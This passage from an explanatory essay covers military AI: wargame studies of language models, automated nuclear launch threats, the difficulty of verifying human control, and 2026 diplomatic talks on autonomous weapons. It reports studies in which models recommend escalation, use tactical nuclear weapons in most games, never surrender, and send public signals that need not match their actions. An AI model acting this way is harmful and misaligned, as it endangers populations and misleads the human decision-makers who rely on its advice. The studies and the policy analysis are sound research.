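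Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with people, which Rivera's study had not done. They gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts working in teams, and to models that simulated such teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but also differed significantly, and how aggressively the models acted depended partly on their instructions. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

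In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale tested seven models on 400 short foreign-policy scenarios. Some, including Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The models also often gave less warlike advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If these differences carried over to real use, two governments consulting the same model could receive different advice in the same position, and a government's choice of supplier would affect how aggressive it was, even with a human in the loop.

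In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model considered the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. In about 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for military targets near the fighting. Computer Weekly summarised this less precisely as AI choosing nuclear escalation in 95 percent of simulated crises. All-out attacks on cities were rare, and no model ever surrendered.

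Payne found that GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. An army that adopted such a system to act faster than a rival would be using it under the kind of pressure in which it escalated. Still, 21 games among three models are a small sample. No human teams played the same game, so the study doesn't show that people would have been more restrained. The games were also simulated, with no real populations at risk.

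These experiments are more relevant to software that advises leaders than to weapons. No publicly known drone chooses its targets by reasoning about strategy as a language model does. But language models already help American military staffs with targeting, and a tired official who follows a model's advice in a crisis would let the model's tendencies shape a decision that formally remains human.

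### Automated nuclear threats

A ruler can also gain from automation without using it to fight. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, argued that a threat becomes more believable if the person making it gives up some control over whether to carry it out. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe, since the leader would probably back down when the time came. Setting a machine to launch automatically makes the threat more believable because the leader no longer has to decide to carry it out.

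In work published in 2026, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz presented British members of parliament and two samples of the British public with a hypothetical crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and made a nuclear threat. They varied whether the threat relied on an automated launch system. Automation could make the threat more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such a system extremely dangerous because it works by raising the risk of nuclear war.

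Survey respondents don't have the allies, intelligence and time that ministers would have in a crisis, so their answers may not match what ministers would decide. Even so, the result gives a government a motive to claim more automation than it has, which makes it easier for others to overestimate how much it has automated. The result also gives the threatened democracy little reason to copy the system. A British dead hand might deter a Russian ruler who could still call off his own, but it would not make the Russian machine itself less likely to fire. If neither side could call off its machine, either one could start a war by accident.

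### Why software is hard to inspect

If both sides would be better off with humans in the loop, they could agree to keep them there. Each would want to check that the other had complied. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and count missiles and warheads. Missiles take years to build and are hard to hide in large numbers.

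Autonomy is much easier to hide. Engineers could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval to attack, then load different software the same day. Even an honest government has a reason not to show inspectors its full code, because that would help an enemy jam or deceive the weapon. Studying attacks afterwards isn't much better, because public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

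Sometimes the hardware suggests that no human was controlling a drone, as with the Russian drones that had no radio. Two states could ban attack drones without a working radio link and check wreckage for violations. This would catch only the clearest cases of autonomous attack, since a drone with a radio can also attack without using it.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control without handing over the software. An army would record each attack, including what the operator saw and did. It would keep the record secret but deposit a *hash*, a short code calculated from the record, which would no longer match if anybody altered the record. If another country suspected a violation, inspectors could ask for that one record and compare it with its hash. This could show that a person had approved a particular attack, but not how carefully he had looked. An army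 could also leave an attack out of the records.

Regime type makes the problem worse because secret programmes are more likely to come to light in the United States than in Russia or China. Those countries could therefore learn more about American compliance than the United States could learn about theirs, and American officials who know this will be reluctant to sign an agreement. A democracy's openness makes its promise more believable, which helps in reaching an agreement, but it doesn't help the democracy check what the other side is doing.

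Rules about visible behaviour avoid some of these difficulties. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other, after a series of collisions and near misses. Horowitz and Scharre have suggested a similar agreement for uncrewed ships and aircraft, which might set how close a drone may come to a foreign vessel. A captain can see whether a drone has come too close, whatever its software was meant to do. Such rules would not keep humans in the loop, but they could reduce the accidents that neither side can prevent alone.

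### What governments have agreed

In 2024, Biden and Xi promised to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia has not. The promise between Biden and Xi may hold even without inspections, since neither country's leader would gain by letting a computer start a nuclear war without him. It is most likely to fail in a crisis, when a leader might want to frighten an opponent by appearing to give up control.

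Broader promises have attracted less support. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which Spain hosted in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including risk assessments, testing and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Although the declaration was not binding, neither the United States nor China signed it. Both had supported a more modest call to action at the first summit in 2023. The division was again not between democracies and autocracies, since Britain, France and Germany signed while the United States did not.

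Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said at the summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. They wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. The comparison holds only if the limits reduce a country's fighting power. Testing a weapon so that it doesn't shoot down friendly aircraft is worth doing whatever the rival does, and so is human approval wherever it helps a force win.

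The review conference of the UN weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and continued into the next morning. Roughly 100 countries wanted binding rules, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel was enough to block the proposal.

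Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the possibility of a binding agreement is "still open". The Red Cross regretted that governments had missed the chance to begin negotiations at once, and pointed out that 163 states had called for them at the General Assembly a month earlier.

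Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were prepared to accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua, which cites The Guardian. Ukraine has more reason than almost any other country to follow Russia in automating, and it has used drones that choose their own targets. It may believe that a rule binding both sides would help it, or that Russia would block the rule, in which case Ukraine gives up nothing by supporting it.

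InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention, where Russia could not block them. Canada held such talks on anti-personnel landmines after the same convention failed to ban them, and more than 120 countries signed the resulting treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the treaty still led many armies to destroy their stocks. In 2025, however, five democracies (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided to leave it because they feared Russia and wanted mines to defend their borders. Members of a ban on autonomous weapons that excluded Russia might also leave if they felt similarly threatened.
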